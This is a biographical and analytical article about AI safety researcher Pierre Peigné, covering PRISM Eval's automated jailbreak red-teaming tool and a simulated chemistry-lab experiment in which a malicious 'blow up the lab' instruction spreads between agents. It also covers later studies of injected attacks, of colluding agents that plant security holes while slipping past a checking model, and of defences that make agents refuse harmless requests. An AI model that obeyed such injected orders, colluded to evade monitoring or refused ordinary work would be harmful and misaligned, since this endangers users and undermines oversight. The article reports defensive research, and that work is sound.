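# Pierre Peigné: career and research in AI safety

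## From the 42 school in Paris to research on language models

Pierre Peigné is a French AI safety researcher who co-founded PRISM Eval, a Paris company that tests AI models, and led its scientific work. A June 2026 paper lists a newer affiliation, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (GPAI Policy Lab), a French nonprofit.

Peigné's work appears under two names, which can make it hard to trace. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists three papers from 2025 under *Pierre Peigné*. The longer form, Peigné-Lefebvre, appears in 2026. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), which proposes a way to check how companies train large AI models, carries both forms. Its online listing names Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, but the paper's author line reads Peigné - Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

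Nearly all of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, with jailbreaks or by other means, to find faults so that developers can fix them. Robustness is how well a model or system keeps to its intended behaviour under such hostile input.

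### Student years at 42

Peigné's documented education is at 42, a tuition-free programming school in Paris, and the evidence for it is a course credit. *Bootcamp Python*, a one-week introduction to the Python programming language from 42 AI, a student association at the school, credits Peigné and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, each with an e-mail address on the school's student domain. Another copy of the 42 AI page lists them under "Contributors", separately from the beta-testers, so both helped to make the course.

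A student address shows that Peigné enrolled at some point, but the sources consulted don't establish when, or whether Peigné finished. 42AI's *Board & Advisors* page later lists Peigné as an AI security researcher at the GPAI Policy Lab, but it doesn't identify which board members are alumni, industry advisers or active members. The sources mention no engineering jobs or earlier studies.

According to 42's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the school has no teachers, lectures, schedules or rankings, and anyone aged 18 or over can apply, with or without a diploma. Applicants take online tests and then a four-week trial, the "Piscine" (French for swimming pool), in which they learn to code and find out whether the method suits them. Across the school's international network, 24,168 people took the trial in 2024 and 40% passed. Students then work on projects and learn from each other.

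Olivier Crouzet of 42 described the method in an interview with Zając (2019), in *Born to Code*. Students get a piece of software to build but no instruction in how to build it. They collect information, filter it "by testing it heavily", and explain to one another how they understand the problem. Crouzet argued that nobody could finish such a project alone.

The Python course came out of the same culture of students teaching students. 42 AI dates from 2017 and exists, according to 42AI's *The organization*, to spread knowledge of AI among 42's students. Volunteers from the association ran the course twice a year at the Paris campus, over five consecutive days, as 42AI's *Bootcamps* page explains. It had five modules:

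- the basics of Python, such as variables, types and functions
- object-oriented programming, a way of organising code around bundles of data and the operations on them
- more advanced Python, including decorators, building a package and running several processes at once
- NumPy, a library for calculating with arrays and matrices
- Pandas, a library for handling tables of data

This course prepared students for machine learning, which the association taught in a second course. The syllabus does not cover language models or safety. The credit matters to Peigné's later career mostly because it also names Feuillade-Montixi, who co-authored the first piece of AI research writing under Peigné's name in the available record.

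### The essay on stochastic parrots

That piece, *The Stochastic Parrot Hypothesis is debatable for the last generation of LLMs* (Feuillade--Montixi and Peigné, 2023), appeared on 7 November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish and argue. It questions the idea that language models reproduce patterns of human speech without understanding what the words mean. It belonged to a series on "LLM psychology", the study of models through their behaviour. Feuillade--Montixi wrote most of it in the first person. Peigné wrote the details of the third argument and a section headed "Other weird phenomenon to consider".

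The essay's central concept is the world model, an internal representation of how the outside world works and how the things in it affect each other. Feuillade-Montixi compared text to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave. On the parrot view, a model may represent the shadows very well without grasping the objects that cast them. The essay offered four kinds of evidence that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had some grasp of the objects. Feuillade-Montixi reported trying each example at least ten times, with GPT-4 succeeding every time, and then publishing the most interesting ones.

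The first argument concerned images in SVG, a format that describes them in code. A blue circle, for example, is a line of code giving its centre, radius and colour. GPT-4 could write such code for a dog and add black spots on request. More surprisingly, it could read the code of a drawing and name what it showed. It identified about 15 simple objects and a rendition of the three wise apes, but mistook an articulated lamp for a street light. Feuillade-Montixi chose a version of the model that, as far as was publicly known, had never trained on images, but acknowledged that it might have had vision training after all, or that OpenAI might have trained it on many labelled SVG files. Another weakness is that GPT-4 itself had produced the drawings, which Feuillade-Montixi then edited by hand, so the model may have been good at reading its own style.

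For the second argument, Feuillade-Montixi asked GPT-4 questions that combined ideas unlikely to have appeared together before, such as how large a gorilla would have to be to fling a car into space, or how many parrots it would take to make a sound audible more than 500 km away. Answering them requires some notion of what lifting or hearing involves physically, and then arithmetic. GPT-4 could closely estimate the cube root of 3.11 million (about 146) without a calculator. The essay conceded that the training data might have contained many similar puzzles.

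The third argument concerned theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. Feuillade-Montixi wrote a story about a telepath in which the reader sees only how the telepath reacts to another character and has to work out what that character was thinking. Five of the 13 people who tried it got it right, as did GPT-4.

In his first passage, Peigné described most tests of theory of mind as ex-ante, meaning that the subject must predict what someone will do and explain why. The telepath story is ex-post, since the action has already happened and the subject only has to explain it. Peigné argued that this better isolates the understanding of other minds, because a model might understand a person well enough to explain an action but not to predict it. Such a model would lose marks for the wrong reason on a test that requires predictions. According to a footnote,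 poor predictions would still point to a weaker world model, though not to the absence of one.

The distinction between explaining and predicting an action is useful, but explanations are harder to test. Many explanations will fit an action once it has happened, and a fluent text generator can easily produce one, whereas a prediction can be checked against what happens. The telepath story partly avoids this problem because it has one intended answer, but an open-ended test of the same kind would not.

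The fourth argument, which Feuillade-Montixi thought the strongest, used short scenes in which the model must keep track of an event's consequences. In one, wind spoils a day at the beach. The prompt asks the character how they feel rather than about the state of the picnic, but a sensible answer requires working out what the wind did. Other scenes involved a tennis ball, burnt lentils and a cup of tea going cold. Feuillade-Montixi required each scene to contain irrelevant objects and an implied or indirect event, and to end with a question about something the event affected only indirectly. GPT-3.5, the previous model, did much worse.

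Peigné's second passage addressed a finding that seemed to count against all this. Researchers had just described the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns from its training data that X is the daughter of Y does not also learn that Y is the parent of X. Anyone who understands families would infer this immediately. Peigné replied that GPT-4 handled such relations very well when both people appeared in the prompt, so the problem was probably in how the model stores facts and not in its understanding of the relation.

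Peigné also suggested a mechanism. Information passes through a language model's layers in one direction. If the model stores facts in earlier layers and does its world modelling in later ones, the later layers may be unable to apply what they represent about families to facts already stored. Peigné proposed looking for this with two techniques for examining a model's internals. The logit lens translates the intermediate layers into words to show what the model would output at that stage, and causal scrubbing swaps internal values to test a theory of what each part does. The essay reports no such experiment, so the mechanism remained a hypothesis.

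### What the critics said

The essay drew 21 comments. Feuillade-Montixi replied to readers, but Peigné did not take part. Fabien Roger only pointed out that some links were broken, while several other readers discussed the essay's content.

David Manheim agreed with the conclusion but doubted that anyone outside OpenAI could support it, because the company had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on. The training data could well have included questions that users had put to earlier models, perhaps with answers written by people. Feuillade-Montixi accepted this but thought the scenes in the fourth argument were unlikely to be in the data because he had made them up. That is a fair reply about those scenes, but it is less convincing for the cotton-candy pyramids and car-throwing gorillas, which are a familiar kind of internet question.

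Manheim's second objection was more fundamental. Even if the model contains something that tracks where the ball went, that representation is connected to real balls through human language, and perhaps nearly all the understanding is in the people who read the output. Manheim compared this to Scott Aaronson's "waterfall argument", in which someone could label the movements of a waterfall so that they spell out a game of chess, but the person writing the labels would be working out the chess moves. Behavioural tests like those in the essay cannot easily answer this objection, because a human reads every result.

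The commenter VeritableCB thought the essay had missed its target altogether. VeritableCB argued that the researchers who coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" knew models could produce impressive text, and that their claim was about where this ability came from. The commenter saw the reversal curse as a textbook case, since the model can name Tom Cruise's mother because people have written about her many times, but fails on the same inference when the facts are new. For VeritableCB, the test that mattered was whether a model could handle an entirely new type of problem. Peigné's passage partly answers this, since GPT-4 did draw the inference when the prompt supplied the facts, though VeritableCB could still call that a well-rehearsed pattern.

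Another reader, lenivchick, complained that the essay replaced one vague term, "truly understanding", with another, "world model". Lenivchick asked whether a model that has learned that one word often follows another has a primitive world model, and if not, why not. Lenivchick wanted anyone who uses the parrot argument to give a criterion based on the model's structure or behaviour, and to explain why human brains meet it and language models do not. This demand is just as awkward for Feuillade-Montixi and Peigné, who defined a world model but gave no threshold for having one. In the replies, Feuillade-Montixi treated the difference as one of degree and, on impression alone, put GPT-4 at roughly 75% of the way from pure parrot to human.

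In a later exchange, readers asked whether the hypothesis implied any claims that could be proved false. The pseudonymous writer gwern said that it did, and that models had already refuted most of them. Another commenter, eggsyntax, traced the testable examples to an earlier paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In the paper's best-known thought experiment, an octopus eavesdrops on messages between two people and learns to imitate them, but cannot help when one of them asks about building a coconut catapult or fighting off a bear. According to the paper, a model trained only on text would also be unable to complete "three plus five equals".

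Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the paper was wrong but that only its arithmetic claim had been refuted. In his view, whether the octopus example had failed depended on how trivial the overheard messages were supposed to be. Gwern replied that the two people in the story discuss all sorts of things, and that systems joining text models to cameras and robots had shown how much such models learn about physical objects from text. Gwern added that the bear question has no single right answer because the advice differs by species. The catapult example closely resembles the essay's beach scene, so the dispute bears directly on the fourth argument. If Greenblatt is right, success on such scenes is evidence against the spirit of the parrot hypothesis but doesn't refute any claim its proponents had committed to.

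The GPT-4 results are now dated, but the question of how much models rely on memory remains. In 2025 a commenter called Noosphere89 attributed much of GPT-4's ability, perhaps almost all, to its having stored nearly the whole internet, but added that this did not make it a parrot. Models have since become much stronger. *Making benchmarks outputs directly useful for AI safety and security* (Peigné - Lefebvre, 2026) describes benchmarks as "saturating fast" and favours tests built from useful unsolved problems. A model that solves one of these cannot have copied the answer, which comes close to the test VeritableCB had asked for.

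### From studying behaviour to testing it

The essay's method was to write a situation, run it several times and infer from the answers what the model could do, without looking inside it. Red-teaming is similar, but the tester wants to know what the model can be made to do against its training. The essay's method probably led Peigné to red-teaming, though this is an inference, because Peigné does not describe the step in either passage of the essay.

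*Nico Miailhe*, a profile of PRISM Eval's chief executive by the research training programme MATS, offers some circumstantial support. It credits the company with leading a new field called "GenAI Cognitive Science", a phrase similar to "LLM psychology". The essay had also called for a way to measure "stochastic parrotness" as a possible criterion for governance, though that passage is in Feuillade-Montixi's voice.

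The two kinds of test need different amounts of evidence. Ten successes out of ten are decent evidence that a model can follow a scene at the beach, but the same number of refusals is weak evidence that it will resist a jailbreak, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

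## PRISM Eval: founders, work and recognition

PRISM Eval started in Paris in 2024. ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge*, a trade-press report, lists the company's specialities as red-teaming, "behavioral interpretability" and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). The company wanted to understand the "cognitive mechanisms" of language models well enough to control their misbehaviour at scale. Its first product was much narrower and tested whether a model keeps to its safeguards.

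### Four founders

The profiles of Nicolas Miailhe, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, Tom David and Peigné list them as co-founders of PRISM Eval. Two came from policy and two from the 42 school.

Miailhe, the chief executive, had the longest public career. He spent 15 years in defence and the defence industry, working on industrial cooperation and technology transfer, according to *Velocity Shock*, an episode of the podcast *Technology and Security* (Hammond-Errey, 2026). In 2014 he co-founded The Future Society, a think tank on AI policy, at the Harvard Kennedy School, and he ran it until December 2023. MATS also credits him with driving the think tank's Athens Roundtable, a yearly forum on AI and the rule of law, from 2019. He has served as an expert for the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body unconnected to the GPAI Policy Lab.

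The incubator Catalyze Impact, which helps people set up AI safety organisations, later invited Miailhe to explain his move from policy to a technical company. Its announcement, *Q&A with Nicolas Miailhe*, described The Future Society as a student initiative that grew to convene more than 5,500 people from over 130 countries. These figures come from publicity for an event, so they were probably chosen to flatter. The announcement also shows that PRISM Eval was a for-profit company, which is less common in AI safety than a nonprofit or a university group. Miailhe had not built tests for language models earlier in his career, but he presumably brought government contacts and experience of running an organisation.

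Feuillade-Montixi had done the most hands-on testing. According to MATS's *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*, the future founder was in the programme's winter 2022–23 cohort, in which 58 scholars worked with 17 mentors, first for six weeks online and then for two months in Berkeley, California. Feuillade-Montixi had no academic background. A February 2023 post on Feuillade-Montixi's profile on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, presents a prompt template for automating evaluation, so the interest in automated tests predates the company by at least a year. Feuillade-Montixi next worked as a contractor at METR (then called ARC Evals), which assesses what advanced models can do, and evaluated GPT-4 there before its release. The profile also lists independent red-teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic and an interest in "model ethology", a term named after the study of animal behaviour.

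David's background was in security policy. He worked at the French Gendarmerie's research centre, on crisis management in a prefect's office, and as a policy officer at Institut Montaigne, a French think tank. According to Oxford AIGI's *Tom David*, he has worked on the security of general-purpose AI since the 2019 language model GPT-2, particularly on loss of control and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Like Feuillade-Montixi, he was a MATS scholar.

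Peigné's title was "co-founder and Chief Science Officer", according to a one-sentence speaker biography that mostly describes the company. The biography was for a talk on 27 February 2025, *Introducing PRISM Eval GenAI dynamic red teaming leaderboard and evaluation tool BET* (Peigné, 2025), which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi hosted. "Scientific lead" is a fair paraphrase, but no available source confirms it as a title or lists the post's duties.

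It is also unclear who built the company's automated red-teaming system. Feuillade-Montixi claims to have created it and to have presented it at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Peigné introduced the same system in Abu Dhabi later that month, using "we" throughout the abstract. The two accounts are compatible, since one person can write a tool while another directs the research around it, but Peigné's job title alone is not enough to credit Peigné with the design.

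### Testing whether safeguards hold

The company called its product line BET, for Behavior Elicitation Tool, and the first product BET Eval. It automates red-teaming. Instead of a person trying one request after another, software puts many requests to a language model and records whether the model refuses or gives way. The French armed forces ministry named three things that it checks, in the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025):

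- whether the model will produce malicious or dangerous content
- whether someone can extract sensitive information from it without permission
- whether a user can get round its safeguards

The tests would show a customer where a model is weak, but the customer would still have to repair it. In April 2025 the company was still developing tools to protect models from the attacks its tests uncovered. A firm that sells both tests and protection gains when its tests find faults, though this is true of much of the security industry. No paying customers or prices are public, so it is unclear how large a business the tests became.

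Peigné's abstract proposed a finer measure of robustness than a success rate: the average number of attempts needed to jailbreak a system. If one model can be jailbroken once in 10 attempts on average and another once in 1,000, a patient tester will eventually jailbreak both. A table that records only whether the tester succeeded would show two failures, while the average would show that the second model takes 100 times as many attempts. The measure partly addresses the problem that an attacker needs to succeed only once, because it gives a rough estimate of the effort that one success requires.

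The measure depends on the tool as well as the model, because a better tester needs fewer attempts. A model that withstands many attempts by one tool may fail after a few by another. Peigné also wrote in his abstract that BET's attempts succeed more often than those of comparable systems. If that is right, BET's figures would be less likely than a weaker tool's to overstate a model's robustness, but the comparison is the company's own. The talk included a leaderboard that compared the robustness of 39 language models.

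In a June 2026 conversation with Hammond-Errey, Miailhe argued against the main alternative, static benchmarks, which put the same prewritten questions to every model. He questioned whether sending a model 50 such prompts could establish that it has or lacks some behaviour. Language models are partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Public prompts also tend to leak into training data, much the same worry that David Manheim had raised about the 2023 essay's tests. Developers under competitive pressure also have reason to measure less carefully. Miailhe concluded that tests should be dynamic and should specify the context in which a behaviour matters, whether they examine a bare model or a complete system built around one.

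Leakage is a serious objection to public test sets. Randomness is a good reason to run each test many times, but it does not by itself count against fixed questions, since a tester can repeat them as often as necessary. Dynamic tests also make models harder to compare, because software that adapts to each model gives no two models quite the same test. A difference in scores could then come from the models or from the path the test happened to take. Miailhe called the science of measuring these systems an unsolved question. He thought it risky to judge one model in isolation and preferred to compare classes of models.

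Miailhe was similarly cautious about interpretability, the study of why models produce the outputs they do and the company's other declared speciality. He described it as a scientific quest of the century but also double-edged. Better understanding of a model's internal workings may help people control it, or may only help developers make it more capable, and he thought nobody yet had a framework for predicting which would happen.

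### The armed forces ministry's prize

The company's main public recognition came on 30 April 2025, when the armed forces ministry awarded it one of two prizes in a challenge on securing AI. The ministry's Defence Innovation Agency and its cyber defence command, COMCYBER, ran the challenge and sat on the jury with experts from the ministry's agency for defence AI and its procurement directorate. The ministry counted "plus d'une dizaine" (more than about ten) of participants, including laboratories, start-ups and large groups.

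The other winner, CEA-List, a laboratory of France's atomic energy commission, worked on a different problem. Its two tools protect systems such as image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, against doctored input, such as a photograph altered slightly so that the system takes a civilian vehicle for a hostile one. PyRAT guards against changes too small for a person to notice, using formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system behaves correctly within stated limits. PARTICUL learns which parts recur across a set of images and gives each new image a confidence score, which helps catch cruder tampering such as a patch stuck onto the picture.

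The prize is decent evidence that professionals who defend military networks looked at PRISM Eval's tool and thought it promising. They had several other entries to choose from, and the company had no say in the decision. The prize is much weaker evidence of how well the tool works, because the ministry published no scores, criteria or test results. Its aim was to identify technologies and assess their potential, which is an earlier stage than certifying a finished product. The two winners also had very different aims, which does not suggest that every entrant did the same task and the best result won, so the prize does not place BET above other red-teaming tools.

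In its announcement, the ministry did not report buying BET or using it to test GenIAlly, its internal AI assistant. It mentioned GenIAlly only as an example of a product that runs on language models, alongside ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat. The challenge's motto was "Se protéger, se défendre" (protect yourself, defend yourself), but PRISM Eval had not yet finished the protective part of its suite.

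### Two collective works of 2025

Peigné's name also appears on two large collaborations from the same spring. The CSAuthors page *Pierre Peigné* lists both, along with a paper from a separate line of research on groups of cooperating AI agents.

*AILuminate* (2025) introduced version 1.0 of a safety benchmark for products built on language models. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. PRISM Eval is one of more than 80 affiliations on the paper, along with NVIDIA, Google DeepMind, NASA and the European Commission's AI Office.

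MLCommons had released a trial version, 0.5, in 2024. While building it, the developers listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on those problems for version 1.0, and that they and others found many more in the following months. The paper turned the growing list into a method for scoring benchmarks, and kept problems on it even where nobody had found a remedy. This history supports part of Miailhe's complaint, since even a careful benchmark with a large staff had faults that surfaced only after its release. It also shows an advantage of shared tests, since outsiders can find and document their faults more easily than those of a company's private tool.

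The other work is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an attempt to agree on which AI safety research problems most need work. It grew out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The organisers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, then revised the text over several rounds of participants' comments.

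Neither list shows much about what Peigné did. With over 100 contributors, one person may have drafted a section and another may have commented on a paragraph, and the author lists do not distinguish between them. The list at the front of the Singapore document names conference participants who contributed to the process but did not necessarily write the text. The text is meant to cover "points of broad consensus", so a participant could accept its general direction and still disagree with particular priorities. Both works do show that, within about a year of the company's founding, Peigné was among the people larger institutions consulted on how to test AI systems.

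### Who remains at the company

At least one founder, Feuillade-Montixi, has since left. Feuillade-Montixi's current GreaterWrong biography reads "ex co-founder of PRISM Eval". An earlier version, which already listed a post from 14 October 2025, still read "co-founder", so the wording changed after that date, though the departure may have come well before the update. Feuillade-Montixi is now founding another company, WeaveMind, and working on a programming language meant to help developers build more robust AI systems.

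David now heads the GPAI Policy Lab, and his Oxford profile refers to PRISM Eval only in the past tense. Peigné has joined the Lab's work on verifying how companies train AI models, according to the co-author's website, *AI evaluation*. Neither has published a leaving date, and Peigné could still have a role or a shareholding in PRISM Eval despite his newer affiliation.

Miailhe's OECD profile still lists him as "Co-founder & CEO - PRISM Eval", as does his page on the funding site Manifund, where he has been donating since 2026. The most recent dated sign that the company is active is from June 2026, when Hammond-Errey introduced him on a podcast as someone who "co founded and leads" it. PRISM Eval therefore probably still existed in mid-2026 with Miailhe in charge. However, podcast hosts usually work from a biography that the guest supplies. The available record has no closure notice, but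 it also has no staff list, company-register entry or recent product release to show how active the company was.

Miailhe also co-founded AI Safety Connect, which brings governments and companies together to coordinate on AI safety. He launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, lists him under that organisation, not PRISM Eval. His main work may have shifted back to diplomacy, or he may simply have taken part on behalf of AI Safety Connect.

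## An experiment on malicious instructions among cooperating AI agents

Peigné's own contribution is much easier to identify in a third paper from 2025, an experiment on groups of AI agents. An agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by running code. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages and work on a shared task. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) asked in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* whether defences that stop a harmful instruction from spreading between agents also make the agents less cooperative. Agents that follow each other's requests without question get a lot done, but an attacker who controls one of them may soon control the rest. Distrusting every message makes agents safer but less useful.

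The paper appeared in April 2025 in the alignment track of AAAI, a large AI conference. Peigné, then at PRISM Eval, was the corresponding author and one of three equal contributors, with Mikolaj Kniejski of Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, and Filip Sondej of Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The other four authors came from Apart Research and the University of Oxford. According to the paper's contribution statement, Peigné alone developed the concept and also contributed to every other listed part of the work, including the experiments, the analysis and the first draft. The idea began at a workshop, and OpenAI funded the research through a grant programme on agents.

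### The simulated laboratory

Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, modelled on a 2023 system but with an AI manager, Atlas, in place of the human researcher who supervised the original. Bohr reviewed literature, Curie handled modelling and code, Deng operated the laboratory robot, Edison designed equipment, Faraday advised on reactions and safety, and Gauss analysed data. The agents could only message each other and run Python code. Before acting, each wrote its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of that plan.

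Every run began with a harmless request to Atlas to improve the crystallinity of a metal-organic framework, a type of porous material. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other agents, chosen at random. The instruction was to carry out a chemical reaction that would blow up the laboratory and to pass the order on. The researchers excluded Atlas because of its authority, and Deng because it would probably have obeyed at once without involving any other agent. A run ended when an agent ran code for the dangerous reaction, when all the agents stopped sending messages, or when they reached a message limit.

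In one undefended run, Faraday received the instruction and sent it to Curie as an urgent order. Curie suspended the crystal project and told Atlas, Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot, and Deng wrote the code. The agents reworded the instruction as they passed it along, so many more versions circulated than the 12 the researchers had written. A filter that only recognised the original wording would have missed most of them.

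### Instructions and "vaccines"

The researchers compared undefended agents with agents under four defences, and gave all seven agents the same defence each time.

- *Passive instructions* were a few sentences in the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before any message. They told the agent to watch for jailbreak attempts and keep to its normal behaviour.
- *Active instructions* also told the agent to warn its colleagues.
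- *Passive vaccines* were false memories of having received a bad request and ignored it. In one, somebody orders the agent to flood the laboratory to test the drains, and the agent treats the message as spam.
- *Active vaccines* were false memories in which the agent also raised the alarm. In one, Atlas appears to order that the microscopes go to an outside address. The agent suspects that someone has hijacked Atlas and alerts a colleague.

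None of the defences mentioned explosions, so the agents had to generalise from a vague warning or from an unrelated episode. However, the vaccines' false memories resemble most of the 12 malicious instructions in tone, because both feature urgent, drastic orders.

The first experiment measured robustness as the share of runs without an explosion. It tested five OpenAI models, running each malicious instruction three times for every combination of model and defence, for a total of 36 runs per combination. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, checked whether each piece of code would start the reaction.

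The second experiment measured cooperation by giving agents odd but harmless requests, such as assessing how industrial solvents affect aquatic life. The researchers took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages, and tested every combination of agent history, model, defence and request, for a total of 5,400 trials. GPT-4o again judged whether the agent followed the request.

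### Results

Each cell below gives robustness first and cooperation second, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccines | Active vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1 / 91.7 | 72.2 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 87.8 | 94.4 / 97.2 | 80.6 / 95.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 / 64.4 | 100 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.8 | 94.4 / 63.9 | 91.7 / 62.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 80.6 / 97.8 | 94.4 / 68.3 | 91.7 / 74.4 | 77.8 / 96.7 | 97.2 / 97.2 |
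| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.6 / 91.7 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 16.7 | 100 / 91.7 | 94.4 / 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 / 92.2 | 69.4 / 63.9 | 80.6 / 77.8 | 50.0 / 91.1 | 86.1 / 90.6 |
| Published average | 76.7 / 87.1 | 87.2 / 52.3 | 87.8 / 60.7 | 83.3 / 87.5 | 90.0 / 87.6 |

On average, all four defences made the laboratory safer. Both kinds of instruction also made agents much less willing to accept an odd request, while the vaccines left cooperation almost unchanged. Peigné and colleagues concluded that active vaccines were the most reliable defence and deserved priority in high-risk settings.

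The raw counts support only part of that. Each robustness average is based on 180 runs. The laboratory survived 162 of them with active vaccines, 158 with active instructions, 157 with passive instructions, 150 with passive vaccines and 138 with no defence. Active vaccines lead active instructions by 2.2 percentage points, which is too little to rank them, since the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) would be about 3.3 points if the runs were independent. Their gain over no defence is 13.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.9 on the same assumption, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. The 6.7-point gain of passive vaccines over no defence could well be due to chance.

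The 180 runs behind each average aren't independent. They all used the same five related models and 12 malicious instructions, so the real uncertainty is larger than these standard errors suggest. Active vaccines saved 24 more runs than no defence, but 13 of those were with just one of the five models, GPT-4o mini. The authors describe some effects as significant, but in the reproducibility checklist attached to the June 2025 version they answered "no" to whether they had used appropriate statistical tests.

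The published cooperation averages differ slightly from those calculated from the table. Its five rows average 87.6%, 53.5%, 59.9%, 88.1% and 87.7%, up to 1.2 points away from the published figures. The conference text also mentions six models, which matches the total of 5,400 trials; five models would give only 4,500. A sixth model included in the averages but left out of the table would explain both discrepancies, though this is a guess. Neither affects the main finding, because the drop under instructions is more than 25 points with either set of averages.

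### Is there really a security tax?

According to the abstract, the defences "tend to decrease collaboration capability", but the table shows this only for the instructions. The August version of GPT-4o is the clearest case of a trade-off. With active instructions, its robustness rose from 80.6% to 100%, but the share of odd requests it followed fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. Passive vaccines gave the same model 100% robustness with no loss of cooperation. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on both measures with instructions. The paper's description of a "potential" trade-off in some models fits the data better than its title does.

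The averages don't support their further suggestion that getting agents to resist actively usually reduces cooperation. Active instructions reduced cooperation less than passive ones, and active vaccines reduced it about as little as passive vaccines. The effect on cooperation depended mainly on whether agents were told to be suspicious or shown an example.

The second experiment may understate how much the vaccines reduce cooperation. All six of its requests were calm, one-sentence research tasks about toxic substances or radiation. An agent that had just read a warning about jailbreaks might reasonably hesitate over them, especially in a laboratory that was supposed to be making crystals. But the vaccines taught agents to distrust urgent orders to do something drastic. One active vaccine shows an agent doubting a human's order to evacuate because of possible contamination. A fair test of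 that vaccine's effect on cooperation would include a real emergency, and the experiment had none.

The experiment also did not measure whether the defended agents made progress on their crystals. Peigné and colleagues acknowledged that following odd requests is only a stand-in for effective collaboration, and recommended measuring what the whole system achieves. They also assumed that adding a defence to an agent with an existing history has the same effect as giving it the defence from the start. The history came from undefended runs in which the agent had worked normally with other agents, which may have made it more compliant than an agent defended from the start.

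It is also unclear how much of the tax is specific to groups of agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, proposes removing the interaction between agents to see whether an effect disappears, shrinks or stays the same. The malicious instruction can't spread without interaction, but the loss of cooperation may not depend on it, because the second experiment scored one agent's response to one request. A single chatbot with the same warning in its prompt might have refused just as often.

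Robustness is an imperfect measure because a run counted as safe if nothing exploded, even if the agents had accepted the plan and then run out of messages or failed to write working code. This could be why GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, matched GPT-4 Turbo when neither had a defence. The researchers partly addressed this weakness by also scoring the agents' behaviour on a five-point scale, from actively resisting the instruction to actively spreading it. The defences also reduced the number of compromised messages, by up to 2.8.

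The authors also noted that they used only one laboratory, one kind of attack and 12 malicious instructions, and that their attacks and defences were simple. They wanted tests against stronger methods, such as automated jailbreaks that try many variations of a prompt. The models tested are also now old. In a simulated market, Microsoft Research found GPT-4o highly vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in other content, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. The exact percentages from the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but defences could easily still make newer agents needlessly suspicious.

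### What later research found

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) takes a term from the experiment's title, ["multi-agent security tax"], and defines it as an observed trade-off in which stronger monitoring and coordination controls reduce harm but also degrade collaboration and task performance.

That definition goes well beyond the evidence, because the laboratory experiment tested neither monitoring nor task performance, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* cites no other work for the term. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) include trade-offs between security, performance and coordination among the topics the new field should study. Christian Schroeder de Witt co-wrote the paper on the experiment and several of the later papers, so those later papers are not fully independent of it.

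Security instructions have had mixed results since. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) added about 500 tokens (word fragments) of security guidelines to every agent in a coding assistant. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, but attacks spread over a conversation still succeeded 46.88% of the time, down from 75%. Persistent attackers got through by disguising their aim as ordinary coding work.

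*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences across several kinds of attack. When users asked web-browsing agents for harmful actions, security instructions cut the rate of those actions from 36% to 7%. The instructions did little when one member of a coding team secretly inserted security holes, lowering the attack's success rate only from 72% to 64%. A second model that checked each action lowered that rate to 12%, but it made no difference when two agents colluded, because each agent's actions looked harmless separately. Wary agents can refuse a bad order, as in Peigné's laboratory, but they are less able to stop sabotage they don't notice. The attacks in *ORBIT* were fixed, so a determined attacker would probably do better against all four defences.

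The defences' effects on ordinary work varied just as much. In the same coding tests, the checking model wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks, but the agents tried again and finished about as many tasks as before. Another defence used a separate model to summarise outside material before the agents saw it, which reduced the share of coding problems they solved by 9.2 percentage points. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reported a much larger drop when developers trained the defence into the model. Task completion rates fell from a range of 50.5% to 86.6% to a range of 1.0% to 80.4%, and the trained models still let most attacks through.

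*SkillShield* (2026), by contrast, found that five existing defences caused no refusals on safety grounds across 731 ordinary coding tasks and six models. Its own security rules caused very few when they named specific dangerous commands, but rules based on broader warning signs led one model to refuse up to 16.3% of tasks in one set-up. The breadth of the rule may help explain the large drop in Peigné's table, since "watch for jailbreaks" is very broad and the requests were unusual. The study counted refusals but did not check whether the models completed the tasks.

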